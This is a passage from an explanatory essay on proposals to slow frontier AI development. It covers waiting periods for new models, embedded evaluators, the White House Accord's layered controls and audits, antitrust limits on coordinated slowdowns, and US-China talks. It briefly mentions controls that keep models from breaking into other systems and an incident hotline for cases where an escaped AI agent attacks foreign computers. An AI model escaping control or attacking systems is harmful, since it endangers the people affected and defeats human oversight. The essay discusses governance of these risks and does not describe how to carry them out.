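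A 90-day wait would not necessarily delay the next model by 90 days, because researchers could keep working with the older one. Suppose a new model would let a company do research k times as fast as the old model does. During a wait of W days, the company does W days of research at the old speed. The new model could have done the same work in W/k days, so the delay is

W − W/k = W(1 − 1/k).

This assumes that the next model takes longer to build than the wait lasts. The formula gives these delays:

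| How much faster research goes with the new model | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 1 day | 5 days | 8 days |
| 2 times | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| 5 times | 11 days | 48 days | 72 days |

The wait therefore slows a developer only a little when AI contributes modestly to research, and much more when each model greatly speeds up work on the next. This suits its purpose of giving people time to study a model before the process accelerates further. The developer can still sell the model during the wait, as long as the model has met the other requirements.

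A waiting period is easier to check than a promise to be careful, since an evaluator inside the company can compare when a model finished training with when researchers began to use it. It is harder to decide which models the waiting period should cover. If the rule applied only to a model much stronger than the last, a developer could divide one large advance into several small ones to avoid the wait. Exempting safety research makes sense, but a model that helps researchers understand how AI works may also help them make it more capable.

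### What the companies have done since

Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators and adopted a waiting period of its own. Parekh (2026) noted in *AI* that this period is only 14 days. If a new model doubled the speed of research, a 14-day wait would delay the next model by about a week.

Anthropic's larger sacrifice is delaying the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Freedom Bunker reports that Amodei attributed the delay to work on security and alignment, not to any particular incident, and said Anthropic would extend it if the work wasn't satisfactory by January. The company also paused new frontier releases until it could better detect misuse. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up half of a three-month lead.

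Anthropic's shares were up about 8%, to $98.85, in early trading after the announcement, Parekh reported. One morning's trading is weak evidence that a stock market listing doesn't make every delay costly, and shareholders might react differently if a rival used those six weeks to take Anthropic's customers.

OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, but Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. Hassabis's support for pacing evidently didn't stop Google from releasing models quickly, though the company may have taken precautions that can't be inferred from those dates.

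The embedded evaluators have also had less access than the companies promised. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi welcomed the commitments by Anthropic and OpenAI but found that neither was giving evaluators everything an employee could see, partly to protect their intellectual property. A rival can't safely slow down based on an evaluator's assurances if the evaluator has seen only part of a company's research.

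### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is the only one of these initiatives that all the leading American developers have signed. President Trump signed it on 29 September with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* describes the four layers of control that each company accepted:

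- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from breaking into other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and makes sure problems are fixed;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from the teams and auditors.

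On 3 December, the companies agreed on dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By the end of the year, each is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum standards for those controls, and each will "aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance.

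These measures could catch a company neglecting its own precautions. But the accord names no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so two companies could pass very different audits. The companies did, however, agree to meet regularly to work out shared standards. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) calls the accord a positive step towards self-regulation that leaves questions about frontier AI unanswered.

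The accord sets no penalties and does not limit how fast companies develop AI, Gan notes. Trump told reporters that the accord was "morally binding" and that AI companies should police themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The signatories acknowledged that it might make sense to turn the controls into law later. Such a law would require audits but would not slow development unless Congress added a limit on its pace, such as Amodei's.

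| | 2023 pause letter | Amodei's proposed law | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Whom it binds** | All AI laboratories | Frontier developers under American law | Six American companies |
| **What it limits or checks** | Training of systems stronger than GPT-4 | Use of new models to build their successors, and safety before further advances | Whether each company's own controls work |
| **Who verifies** | Left open, though the pause had to be verifiable | Independent testers and embedded evaluators | An auditor that each company hires |
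| **What enforces it** | Governments, if companies refused to pause | Government power to block unsafe models | Reputation |

### Why an agreement on speed may be illegal

The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. If two bakeries agree to bake less bread to raise prices, a court will normally rule the agreement illegal without considering whether it had any benefits. For many other agreements, courts weigh the benefits against the harm to competition.

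An agreement to develop AI more slowly could look like an agreement between competitors to limit production. Suppose two developers could each release a better model in March but agree to wait until June. A subscriber who pays $20 a month then spends $60 on three months of the older model. Without the agreement, either company could have won customers by launching in March, giving the subscriber a better model for the same $60.

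A safety motive may not protect an agreement to slow down from US antitrust law. In 1978, the Supreme Court ruled against a society of professional engineers that had forbidden its members to bid against each other on price. The society argued that competitive bidding would lead to cheap, dangerous buildings. The court replied that the Sherman Act does not allow the defence that competition itself is harmful. Developers that defended an agreement to slow down by saying that racing is dangerous would be making a similar argument.

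Four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on 18 September, six days after Amodei's first essay. They want to represent paying subscribers across the United States. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs treat the executives' public statements of support on 12 September as the main evidence of an illegal agreement, and that they also cite the employees' July letter. The plaintiffs object to what they call the "shortcut" of collective restraint, but not to a company slowing down on its own.

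The plaintiffs' hardest task will probably be to prove that the companies agreed to anything. Executives who publicly support the same idea haven't necessarily made a deal, and Anthropic and OpenAI both launched models four days after the suit. American law also generally protects companies that jointly ask the government for new rules, as the July signatories did. But the case shows why company lawyers might advise against a private meeting about release dates, since a plaintiff who wins an antitrust case can recover three times the damage.

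Amodei had already asked the government to mediate talks between developers "or at least enable" them by issuing "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman welcomed consistent federal safety requirements but said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a law before starting work. The two may have had different kinds of cooperation in mind. Companies can usually compare safety tests without restricting anyone's output, while an agreement to delay models restricts it directly.

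A waiver from the Justice Department could reassure companies that federal prosecutors wouldn't sue, but it wouldn't stop state attorneys general or private plaintiffs from suing. Only Congress could fully protect an agreement from lawsuits like the subscribers'.

### Legal routes to cooperation

Ten months before the lawsuit, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) described how cooperation between frontier developers might break antitrust law by restricting output, fixing prices, dividing up markets or sharing commercially sensitive information. Even a weak legal case can discourage cooperation if companies fear having to fight it. Anthropic had already asked regulators in 2024 for guidance on which kinds of safety coordination were allowed.

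Felstead lists several forms of cooperation with very different legal risks. Developers could test each other's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in a 2025 pilot. They could also report accidents and near misses to each other, share safety methods, pool computing power for safety research or write common standards. None of these requires a company to hold back a product, although the discussions could reveal secrets about future products. An agreement to pause development when a model crosses a danger threshold would do far more to slow a race but would be much harder to defend legally.

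Felstead proposes two main routes:

- **Legislation.** Congress could create safe harbours for AI safety work, modelled on existing laws that encourage companies to share information or do research together.
- **Guidance.** Regulators could use their existing powers to explain which forms of cooperation they would accept. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission had general guidelines on collaboration between competitors from 2000 until 2024.

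Congress could copy a law such as the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which makes courts weigh the benefits of joint research ventures and limits damages to the actual loss if the companies notified the government in advance. A similar law would suit a shared safety laboratory better than a pause, because the Act encourages joint research rather than agreements to stop.

A compulsory waiting period would avoid much of the problem. If Congress made every frontier developer wait 90 days, each would be obeying the law and wouldn't need to make a deal with its rivals. This is a strong practical reason to prefer legislation to a private pact. Another is that a pact can't bind a company that refuses to join.

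### Whether slowing down protects the leaders

Opponents suspect that the largest companies want rules to protect themselves from competition. The Blaze's *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* (2026) argues that large firms can pay for compliance and influence common standards more easily than new competitors can. It also recalls that Amodei was research director at OpenAI when the company held back GPT-2, a model that now looks primitive. Freedom Bunker reports that Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, complained that Amodei spoke at length about aligning AI but said nothing about aligning the officials who could shut it down.

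The objection is stronger against some parts of Amodei's outline than others. Audits, risk assessments and evaluators cost money whatever a company's size. If they cost $20 million a year, that would be 0.04% of revenue for a developer with $50 billion but 20% for one with $100 million. A waiting period could have the opposite effect if it covered only models that advance the frontier, because the leader would have to wait while its followers caught up.

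The companies' wider proposals also deserve suspicion where they would weaken competitors. Anthropic wants a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation", in which a developer trains its model on a rival model's answers, though it says it has never advocated a ban on open weights, according to Willison. Distillation can spread dangerous abilities, but it is also one of the cheapest ways to catch up with Anthropic. Alberto noted that some commentators read Amodei's first essay as marketing for the company's share offering. His motives are a good reason to let someone other than the leading companies write the details, though they don't settle whether the proposal would work.

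### What a delay would cost

Slower progress would also delay benefits. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If a six-week pause caused an equal delay in curing a disease that kills a million people a year, about 115,000 more people would die.

Whether a six-week pause is worth the deaths it would cause depends on how much it reduces the risk of catastrophe. If the catastrophe would kill a million people, the pause would have to reduce its probability by about 11.5 percentage points to prevent as many deaths as it causes. If the catastrophe would kill everyone alive, a reduction of about one in 70,000 would be enough. People who disagree about pacing often differ mainly on which of these disasters is realistic and whether researchers would learn anything useful during the pause.

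The actual loss could be smaller, since customers would keep the models already on sale and a new drug still needs years of trials. It could be larger if a temporary rule became permanent.

Others think pacing is far too weak. Common Dreams reported that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on AI that exceeds human capabilities. Amodei rejects a pause or ban because he thinks authoritarian states might build such AI first and believes developers can build it safely. thezvi complains that Amodei doesn't explain the second belief, and wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant country.

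### China

An American speed limit would not bind DeepSeek or Alibaba. Amodei estimates that leading American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. In the example above, where a new model doubles the speed of research, a wait of 60 to 90 days delays each generation by 30 to 45 days. If Chinese developers kept their old pace, a 6-month lead would disappear after four to six generations.

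That would leave a limited time to negotiate. Chinese developers might also slow down somewhat without an agreement, because they learn from American models and would have fewer new ones to learn from. Amodei wants to preserve the American lead by restricting China's access to advanced chips and preventing the theft of models. These measures would make a slowdown safer for the United States but an agreement less attractive to China, which would be accepting limits while its rival tried to hold it back.

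Chinese state media made this objection immediately. China Daily compared the proposed framework to a club that writes its membership rules before announcing the guest list, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* (2026). The Global Times called Amodei's plan an attempt to keep China out of global AI governance, Alberto reported. Trump also called the idea that AI might take over the world a "HOAX".

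The United States and China have nevertheless begun to talk. During Xi Jinping's state visit in September, they agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, a step that Amodei welcomed. The hotline does not limit what either side builds, but it could help if an escaped agent from one country attacked computers in the other, because officials could explain that nobody had ordered the attack.

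Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI under human control. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included that agreement.

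Neither meeting produced a limit on the speed of development or a way for each country to inspect the other's laboratories. Inspection may be harder to negotiate. Anthropic and OpenAI have been reluctant to show everything even to evaluators they invited, and the American and Chinese governments would have to open some of their most valuable research to a military rival.
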